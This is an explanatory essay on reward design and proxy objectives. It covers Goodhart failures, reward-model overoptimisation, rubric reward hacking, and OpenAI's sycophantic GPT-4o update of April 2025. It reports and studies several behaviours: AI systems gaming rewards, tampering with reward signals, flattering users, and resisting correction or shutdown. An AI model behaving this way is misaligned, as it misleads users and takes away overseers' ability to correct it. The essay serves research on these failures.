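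Bowling and colleagues reply that the music example violates their fifth condition, and that the agent can get round it by keeping track of more of its history. If the assistant observes in the evening whether it played music that morning, the designer can reward music only after a silent morning and silence only after a musical one. (Abel and colleagues also describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, but since they always lead to the same outcomes, it is hard to see why anyone would need to.)

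The failures so far therefore occur because the agent observes too little, and a single number is enough once it observes more. Another solution is to use several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward with several dimensions can pick out that set. In the music example, the owner could count music and silence separately and require at least one of each per day.

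### Is one number enough?

Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, suggest that an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, memory, language and other abilities because it needs them to earn that reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about their location. They distinguish this claim about intelligence from the reward hypothesis. They add that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

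In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that instead of a single reward number, agents should have vector rewards, with a separate number for each objective, and a rule for choosing between the resulting combinations. One of their reasons is that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose an agent has three policies and we score each for health and friendship.

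| Policy | Health | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

Someone who judges lives by their worst aspect will choose the third policy. But no fixed weighting selects it, because whatever share of the weight goes to health, either the first or the second policy scores at least 5, and the third scores 4. This is a good objection to fixed weights but not to using a single reward, because a designer could use the smaller of the two totals at the end as the reward, and the third policy would then score highest.

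Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. The brain may value food and drink in something like a common currency, but the exchange rate changes with hunger and thirst. Again, a single reward could allow for this if the agent's observations included how hungry it was. Their practical arguments are stronger. If an agent has learned about each objective separately, its owners can change the weights later without retraining it from scratch. When it does something undesirable, they can also see which trade-off it made, whereas with a single reward they can see only that it chose the action with the highest total.

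Silver and colleagues give the encouraging example of an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a pebble-collecting company. This example also worries Vamplew and colleagues, who compare it to the thought experiment of a superintelligent agent that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Separate scores for safety and for pebbles would make such a trade-off easier to notice, but somebody would still have to choose a rule that limits pebble collecting.

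Designers who use a single reward have to choose weights explicitly. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that search for information to answer questions. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, then adds 0.25 times a second score, also from 0 to 1, for progress in finding the relevant material. When several attempts at a question are equally right or wrong, this bonus still gives the agent something to learn from. A perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one, but an answer that scores 0.6 for correctness with full progress gets 0.85 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 with no progress. The paper tests several weights on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often this kind of reversal happens before settling on 0.25.

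### Any chance of the higher pleasure

Vamplew and colleagues mention lexical superiority, a kind of preference that is a problem for any single reward number, however much the agent observes. Mill's readers have found it in his account of higher pleasures. Suppose an agent acts for someone who ranks the pleasure of reading *Pride and Prejudice* lexically above the pleasure of lemonade. The agent can get her lemonade for certain, or take a gamble that gives her the novel with probability *p* and otherwise nothing.

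Continuity requires some probability *p* at which the gamble and the lemonade are equally good, but for this agent there is no such *p*. The agent prefers the gamble whenever *p* is above zero, because any chance of the higher pleasure matters more to it than any amount of the lower. When *p* is zero, the gamble offers nothing, so the agent prefers the lemonade.

Suppose we write this preference as a reward, with 0 for nothing, 1 for lemonade and *R* for the novel. The gamble's expected reward is *pR*, which is less than 1 whenever *p* is below 1/*R*. If *R* is a million, the agent chooses the lemonade once the chance of the novel falls below one in a million. Raising *R* to a billion only lowers that threshold to one in a billion. Setting the reward for lemonade to 0 would leave the agent indifferent between lemonade and nothing. No finite reward fits, and an infinite reward for the novel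 would give a tiny chance of it the same expected reward as a near-certainty.

Gambles create a further difficulty for scoring lexical rankings. The score *h* + *l*/(*l* + 1) works for whole units of higher pleasure *h* and lower pleasure *l* when outcomes are certain, but it fails for gambles. One lower unit scores 0.5, and a ten per cent chance of one higher unit has an expected score of 0.1, so an agent that maximises the expected score takes the lower unit.

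Bowling and colleagues point out that the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions. An assistant that kept two scores in this way, and compared the expected amounts of higher pleasure first, would not fetch lemonade if another action raised the chance of reading by even one in a billion. Some other action nearly always would, so the assistant would almost never fetch lemonade.

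Many people will take this as a reason to reject lexical superiority, and a hedonist who does so can use a large finite *R*. In practice, the agent may even behave the same way. Any *R* above 1,000 would be enough if every change the agent could make to the chance of reading were at least one in a thousand, and at most one lemonade were at stake. But rejecting lexical superiority is a further claim about how pleasures compare. Monism doesn't imply that claim, so having only one good doesn't by itself guarantee a single reward function.

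Monists can also violate other conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function cannot encode goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable things. Someone who recognises pleasure as the only good still violates completeness if she thinks the pleasure of a cigar is neither greater than, less than, nor equal to that of a symphony.

A limit on pain can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constraints in general. Suppose a planner maximises expected joy as long as expected pain is no more than 3. Plan A has joy of 5 and pain of 2. Plan B has joy of 8 and pain of 4, so the planner rejects it and chooses A. Now replace each plan with a coin flip between that plan and an afternoon with neither joy nor pain. The flip with A has expected joy of 2.5 and expected pain of 1, while the flip with B has 4 and 2. Both are within the limit,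 so the planner now prefers the flip with B. It isn't obvious that anyone should want such a limit, but designers do use them.

### Learning the number from people's judgements

A designer who accepts all five conditions still needs the numbers, and one way to get them is to learn them from people. *Happiness*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, describes models that estimate a wellbeing function, which scores every situation by how good it is for the people in it. Researchers trained one model on video clips and people's emotional responses to them, and another on written scenarios that people had rated for pleasantness.

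In one of the textbook's examples, a runaway train is heading for three people and the narrator can divert it towards one. The second model scores pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9. The order seems right, but it is less clear what the numbers measure. If the score were the sum of everyone's losses, three deaths should be about three times as bad as one, but −7.9 is only 1.7 times −4.6. People rating a scenario's unpleasantness are probably not adding up the welfare of everybody in it.

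Ratings that only put scenarios in the right order are not enough for an agent that takes risks, because its choices also depend on the gaps between scores. Suppose the agent can either accept an outcome that scores −4.6 or take a gamble with an even chance of scoring −7.9 or 0. The gamble averages −3.95, so the agent takes it. If the worst outcome had scored −12 instead of −7.9, the order would have been the same, but the gamble would have averaged −6 and the agent would have refused it.

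A full wellbeing function would also need to specify how much future people count, how to treat risk, and when the pain of studying or exercise is worth it. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom the textbook cites, estimates that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. No set of ratings could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, so the model has to generalise from scenarios that people have rated to ones they haven't.

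The most serious objection is that an agent trained to increase the score may raise it without making anyone happier. This could happen in at least two ways. The agent might find situations that the model wrongly scores highly, for example because they resemble happy scenes in the model's training data. Or it might interfere with whatever produces the score, which researchers call reward tampering. Better ratings would reduce the first problem but would do little about the second.

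The textbook discusses a different worry, that a powerful system told to increase happiness might "wirehead humanity" by stimulating people's pleasure centres directly. In this case the reward signal could be accurate. If happiness is pleasure and the stimulation is very pleasant, a hedonist has to accept the outcome or explain what is wrong with it. A pluralist can reply that people would lose friendship, achievement and control over their own lives. Measuring pleasure better would not prevent this outcome, because the outcome would satisfy the objective.

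Using the function only as a filter, which the textbook calls an artificial conscience, puts less pressure on it. The agent keeps its ordinary goal, but if an action's wellbeing score falls below a threshold, the designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's estimate of the reward the action will bring. This would have helped when a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge and it told her to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger. The size of the penalty is another exchange rate, though. If it is 50 points and a harmful action is worth 60 more than the best harmless one, the agent still takes the harmful action.

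### Happiness as pleasant surprise

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) accept that reward corresponds to pleasure but reject it as a measure of happiness. The psychological work on moments of pleasure, by contrast, suggests measuring how well an agent is doing by its reward. Daswani and Leike's formal reason is that adding 100 to every reward leaves all the agent's choices the same, so it shouldn't turn an unhappy agent into a happy one. They leave aside whether such agents feel anything.

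They define happiness as the difference between how well things turn out and how well the agent expected them to. If *V* is the agent's estimate of its future rewards, its happiness at one step is

reward + γ × (new *V*) − (old *V*)

where γ is the discount factor. Many learning methods already calculate this quantity, the temporal difference error, and use it to correct the agent's estimates. It has two parts. One is the surprise in the reward just received, and the other is the change in what the agent expects later. In their example, Mary gets an unexpected free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but the bad news about her future outweighs it.

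An agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out on average. This fits the finding that people often return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. It is also a strange result for anyone who hoped to maximise this kind of happiness, because an agent that knows it will get 10 points of reward every day is no happier than one that knows it will get 1.

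Apart from luck, the only source of happiness is underestimating the world, so making happiness the objective would reward low expectations. Suppose that rewards are never negative, γ is 0.9, and the agent's estimate *V* is stuck at −100. A step with no reward then has a happiness of 0 − 90 + 100 = 10. The agent could repeat this forever if it never learned. Daswani and Leike note that such an agent wouldn't take sensible actions, and they don't propose the definition as an objective. They write that an agent that maximised its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

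Even on their definition, more pessimism doesn't always bring more happiness, because it can stop an agent from finding better rewards. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or lose 1 point to move to a place that gives 2 points at every step. A pessimistic agent never tries the move and has zero happiness. A slightly optimistic one is unhappy for one step and then happy until its expectations rise to match the reward.

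The evidence that people's happiness works this way is inconclusive. Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which people chose between sure rewards and gambles and reported how happy they were. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for a model that used only the rewards. The expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

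A hedonist can accept that the definition describes one feeling, pleasant surprise, but deny that this feeling is the good. If pleasure corresponds to reward, the agent that gets 10 points a day has a much better life than the one that gets 1, whatever each expected. The hedonist has particular reason to resist treating pleasant surprise as the good for people, because a system that maximised it could do well by giving them gloomy forecasts.

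### Objectives that stay uncertain

All these proposals give the agent a definite ranking of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that agents making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have one. He starts from theorems by Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One plausible principle is that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Another is that a population doesn't become worse if its members become better off and more people with good lives join them. Arrhenius proved that no ranking can satisfy a few such principles together, because they require each population in a series to be at least as good as the next, and yet the last to be better than the first. The principles are only about how much welfare people have, so a monist about welfare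 faces this problem even if she can measure welfare perfectly.

Eckersley would let the objective leave some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be undecided. If only one were, transitivity would settle it from the others, and the contradiction would return.

He also suggests giving the agent probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B, but this approach has a limit too. If *n* principles form a circle, every ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated, which is 25 per cent or more when there are four principles.

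He thinks uncertainty would also make powerful agents safer. An agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to stop people from interfering. He conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives would disempower others only if those others threatened a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and whether it holds depends on what the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent that is unsure how to weigh joy against calm may still be quite sure that it can provide more of both if nobody switches it off.

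The drawback is that when the objective doesn't rank the available options, the agent is, in Eckersley's words, "left torn and unable to act". It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal. If the agent assigns probabilities to different rankings, it can take the action most likely to be best when that action is far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise ask for supervision. Comparing options two at a time can still produce a cycle. Suppose the agent thinks three rankings are equally likely: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It is two-thirds sure that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A, so if it always swapped what it had for something probably better, it would never settle on one.

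Of the two afternoons from the beginning, A wins by 8 to 7 if joy and calm count equally, and B wins by 15 to 10 if joy counts double. An agent that thinks the two weightings equally likely could average the scores, giving 9 for A and 11 for B, and choose B. But this is the same as giving joy a fixed weight of 1.5, and it assumes that a point is worth the same under both weightings. An agent that keeps only the two rankings has no reason to choose either afternoon. It will ask the person whose afternoon it is, and if she doesn't know how much joy should count relative to calm, it will have to pick at random or leave her without a plan.

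## An optimiser given only some of the components

Designers often leave a component such as calm out of an agent's objective altogether, because they can't measure it or didn't think of it. An agent that is only unsure how to weigh calm against joy at least has both in its objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) compare designers who omit components to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved when his food did too. They worked out when pursuing such an incomplete objective must eventually do harm.

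### Ten free hours

Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week, and the only good is her happiness, which equals √*a* + √*b*, where *a* is the hours she spends with friends and *b* the hours she spends playing music. Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. She now spends three hours on each and wastes the other four. She then gets a scheduling assistant whose objective counts only *a*.

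| | Hours with friends (the proxy) | Hours of music | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| No wasted hours left | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the assistant replaces only wasted hours, so her happiness rises. Once those are gone, it can add an hour with friends only by taking one from music, and by then she would gain more from an extra hour of music than from another hour with friends. She ends up less happy than before she had the assistant.

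Someone who tested the assistant for a few weeks would see the proxy and her happiness rise together, but that doesn't show the proxy is safe to maximise. Comparing her happiness with its starting level would also give little warning, because she stays happier than at the start until she has only about six minutes of music a week. A better test is whether her happiness is still rising.

### The theorem and its conditions

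In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which correspond to the components of the good, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes share a resource limit, and at that limit, raising one requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

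If the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute must be at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could lower an uncounted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted one. This is why the woman loses all her music. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result may not be terrible, since the lowest level may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy does unlimited harm. For every level of the good, however low, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the state becoming either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy brings the good to or below any chosen level, provided that an uncounted attribute can fall far enough.

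The proof is short:

1. Among the possible states that are at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists.
2. Starting from that state, the agent can lower an uncounted attribute and raise a counted one, which gives a still higher proxy score.
3. The new state must be worse than the chosen level, because the first state had the highest score of all those that were good enough.
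4. An agent that pushes the proxy to its maximum must therefore end up below the chosen level.

No optimisation method avoids this. But the harm in the scheduling example is limited. Hours of music can't fall below zero, so happiness can't fall below 3.16.

Suppose a good has two attributes, and each contributes 1 − 2^(−*x*), where *x* is its amount and can be negative. An attribute contributes almost 1 at an amount of 10, nothing at 0, and −1,023 at −10. If the two amounts can add up to at most 10, the best state has 5 of each and a total of 1.94. An agent that counts only the first attribute could move to 20 and −10, where the total is about −1,022, and it would still have reason to increase the first attribute further.

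The theorem doesn't cover every kind of good. Suppose that the good is *a* + *b*, that the sum can be at most 10, and that *a* and *b* can each be negative. An agent that counts only *a* could raise *a* to 1,000 and lower *b* to −990, and the total would still be 10, because the two components are perfect substitutes. The set of good enough states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever compactness fails in this way, there is some incomplete proxy for which harm isn't guaranteed.

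The paper also gives a simpler condition that is enough for compactness. An attribute's sensitivity is the good it adds per unit of resource it uses. Under some technical assumptions, the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the amount of that attribute grows. This can happen because people value further units less or because further units take more resources to produce.

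Their own example involves the second reason. A company's recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The good is the sum of the four, but the limit applies to the sum of their squares, so the higher an attribute already is, the more of the limit each further increase uses up. When the company counts only revenue and engagement, the total good rises, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the company counts, the total eventually falls below its starting level.

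### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One remedy is to make the agent leave uncounted attributes as they are. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the good, as long as the proxy scores the counted attributes correctly. The scheduling assistant would stop at seven hours with friends and three of music. But designers would have to protect things they may never have listed. If the woman knew to protect her music, she could have included it in the objective. Researchers have tried penalising large changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

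The other remedy is to let people change the proxy as the agent works. This guarantees nothing if the agent might destroy a great deal of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, since the only safe choice would be to switch the agent off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, giving up uncounted attributes only where this helps the counted ones. Under this assumption, small gains in the proxy are gains in the good if the proxy always counts the most sensitive attributes.

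At seven hours with friends and three of music, the woman should therefore switch the objective to music. The assistant then starts to move hours back to music, and she should stop it at five hours of each, when an extra hour of one is worth no more than an extra hour of the other. Her happiness is then 4.47, the highest possible. But if she doesn't check until the assistant has reached two hours with friends and eight of music, her happiness is 4.24, which is lower than when she made the switch. The remedy works only if people check often enough to keep up with the agent's changes, and if the agent doesn't stop them from changing its objective.

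When there are many attributes, the two remedies together can reach the best possible state. At each review, the person lets the agent trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, with all the others fixed. The objective never needs to list more than two attributes at once, however many there are. But to choose those two, the person still needs a good idea of how much each component adds to her happiness. Being able to measure the good along the way therefore becomes more important than it would be without these remedies, while writing a complete objective in advance becomes less so.

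### How a proxy and its good come apart

Leaving out a component is only one way for a proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure:

- *Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a proxy is the good plus random error, the options with the highest scores usually owe part of them to lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
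- *Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than those it was built for.
- *Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the good. A teacher can raise test scores by changing the grades, without anyone learning more.
- *Adversarial* failure comes from other agents with their own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

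Regressional failure is the mildest in the simplest case, where the good and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. For options with a given proxy score, the average good is then

mean good + (score − mean score) × variance of good / (variance of good + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, the good increases on average by half as much as the score. Because the average good always rises with the score, this kind of noise can't explain a good that rises and then falls.

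The scheduling assistant's failure is extremal. Time with friends tracks the woman's happiness only while she has wasted hours to replace. *Embedded Agency* says such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because they appear only once the optimisation is strong enough. Someone who has data only from ordinary weeks can estimate how noisy the proxy is, but can't tell from it what will happen when the wasted hours run out.

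### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers can study this experimentally with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a second model trained on human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. To see whether training goes too far, researchers need to compare the reward model's scores with people's real preferences, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive.

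Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 per cent of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

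The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. These formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

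The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold-standard score to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep favouring length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate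 reward model. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimisation in that study and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimise when the proxy has learned from a limited number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

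√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the designers allow. The fit was very close, with *R*² between 97 and 99 per cent. Once *K* is about as large as log *M*, optimising further brings no more gain and risks a loss. Collecting more data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

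These experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the model that supplied its training labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the labels and what people want. More comparisons can narrow the first gap, but they won't make the proxy include a component of the good that the people making the comparisons ignore.

### Rewards with many criteria

An obvious response to missing components is to list more of them. Some developers now write a rubric for each question, such as a list of symptoms that a medical answer should mention. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Each criterion is either met or not, like the indicators in Bhutan's index.

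In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. They compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three stronger models to check the results. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which answers had just begun to get credit and counted how many all three panel models judged unmet.

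| | Cheap judge: first to last check | Accurate judge: range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the less accurate judge, a growing share of the new credit was undeserved. This judge often gave credit for an answer that met only part of a criterion or implied what it should have stated. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the accurate judge was still improving when training ended.

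But a more accurate judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the accurate judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

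This may be because about 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics was on things that an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent was on being correct or avoiding faults. It is much easier to list facts that an answer should mention than every way in which it could be misleading or bloated. This resembles the scheduling example, because adding material makes an answer more complete but less concise, and the reward counted mostly completeness. The evidence is only correlational, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. They also ran each set-up only once, and all their judges were language models.

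Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also found that scores rose and then fell. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge and used a stronger judge to score its answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers rose to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. These falls can't be explained by the stronger judge being harsher by a constant amount, because its score would then be lower throughout but would still rise.

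Their remedy is to leave a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that the same shortcut doesn't earn a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge gave an average score late in training of 57.4 per cent in science, compared with 50.4 when none were left out, and 30.1 in medicine, compared with 28.2. But the medical peak hardly changed, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Leaving criteria out at random makes the rubric harder to exploit, but the reward still omits any quality that was never in the rubric.

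Overlapping criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria require nearly the same thing and each has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the results further. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

### When a few errors are enormous

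The claim that noise reduces the gains from optimisation without reversing them depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a proxy that equals the good plus an error, and an agent that accepts only options whose proxy score is above some very high threshold. The result depends on whether the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution, or heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rare more slowly.

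If the error is light-tailed and independent of the good, raising the required score increases the expected good without limit, provided that the good has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the good's, almost every option with an extreme score gets it from a very large error. As the required score rises, the expected good falls back to the average for options picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the good's, a higher score even goes with less of the good among the highest-scoring options.

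A penalty on KL divergence, which designers use to keep a model close to its original behaviour, doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose an agent behaves as before except that, once in a million times, it takes an action with a score of 100 million. Its average score rises by about 100, although its behaviour has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the original behaviour are heavy-tailed, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

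They tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think probably fails in practice. The rubric experiments are another reason for caution, because the quality of the answers fell even though rubric rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so no single error can be enormous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Training can do harm by steadily increasing the bias, even if the noise is harmless.

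### When an incomplete proxy is good enough

The scheduling assistant does harm because time with friends competes with music. If all her friends were musicians and they always played together, more time with them would mean more music, and the proxy would be safe. The proxy would also be good enough for choosing between a few ordinary weeks, none with close to ten hours with friends. And if she always kept one hour a week for music, her happiness could not fall below 4.00, which is still higher than where she started. An incomplete proxy is least risky when the missing components rise along with the counted ones, when the agent has few options, or when something else keeps the missing components at a tolerable level.

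Stopping early helps if someone knows when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The proxy can't show when to stop. In all four main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

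Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric provided, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. In every run, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This could save a lot of expensive judging. But the panel's score was itself based on the rubric, so a developer who relied on this sign could still train a model to write complete but bloated answers.

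Combining several proxies can reduce errors that differ between them. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which using several reward models together, or scoring uncertain answers low, reduced overoptimisation. But averaging ten proxies for the woman's happiness wouldn't help her if none of them counted music.

Including music in the objective would help her a great deal, even with a badly wrong weight. If the assistant maximises √*a* + ½√*b*, it gives her eight hours with friends and two of music, and her happiness is 4.24. Any weight on √*b* above about a tenth leaves her happier than at the start. But if the assistant maximises *a* + 0.9*b*, it takes away all her music, because an hour with friends always scores higher than an hour of music. Her happiness is then 3.16, the same as if the objective had left music out, even though the two weights are nearly equal.

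## User approval in the training of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. This proxy had gaps similar to those in the imaginary scheduling assistant example. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

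### What changed in training

OpenAI first explained the problem on 29 April 2025 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, named after the language model behind ChatGPT. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a longer and more complicated explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer combines several signals. OpenAI says that when choosing these signals it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like them. It also says that the signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves. These weights determine how much extra user approval makes up for a loss of accuracy.

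The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

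Changes can be harmful in combination even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose a developer adds two new signals that both favour flattery and gives each 20 per cent of the total weight, taking that weight from the primary signal.

| | Primary signal | Each new signal | Total with one new signal | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

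A developer who tested the new signals one at a time would find that the honest answer still scored higher. The flattering answer scores higher once the new signals' combined weight is more than a third of the total. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely this example matches what happened.

### Good scores and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering personality and skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so the trial couldn't provide an independent check on that signal.

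Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

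The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try certain models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In the first account, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure this.

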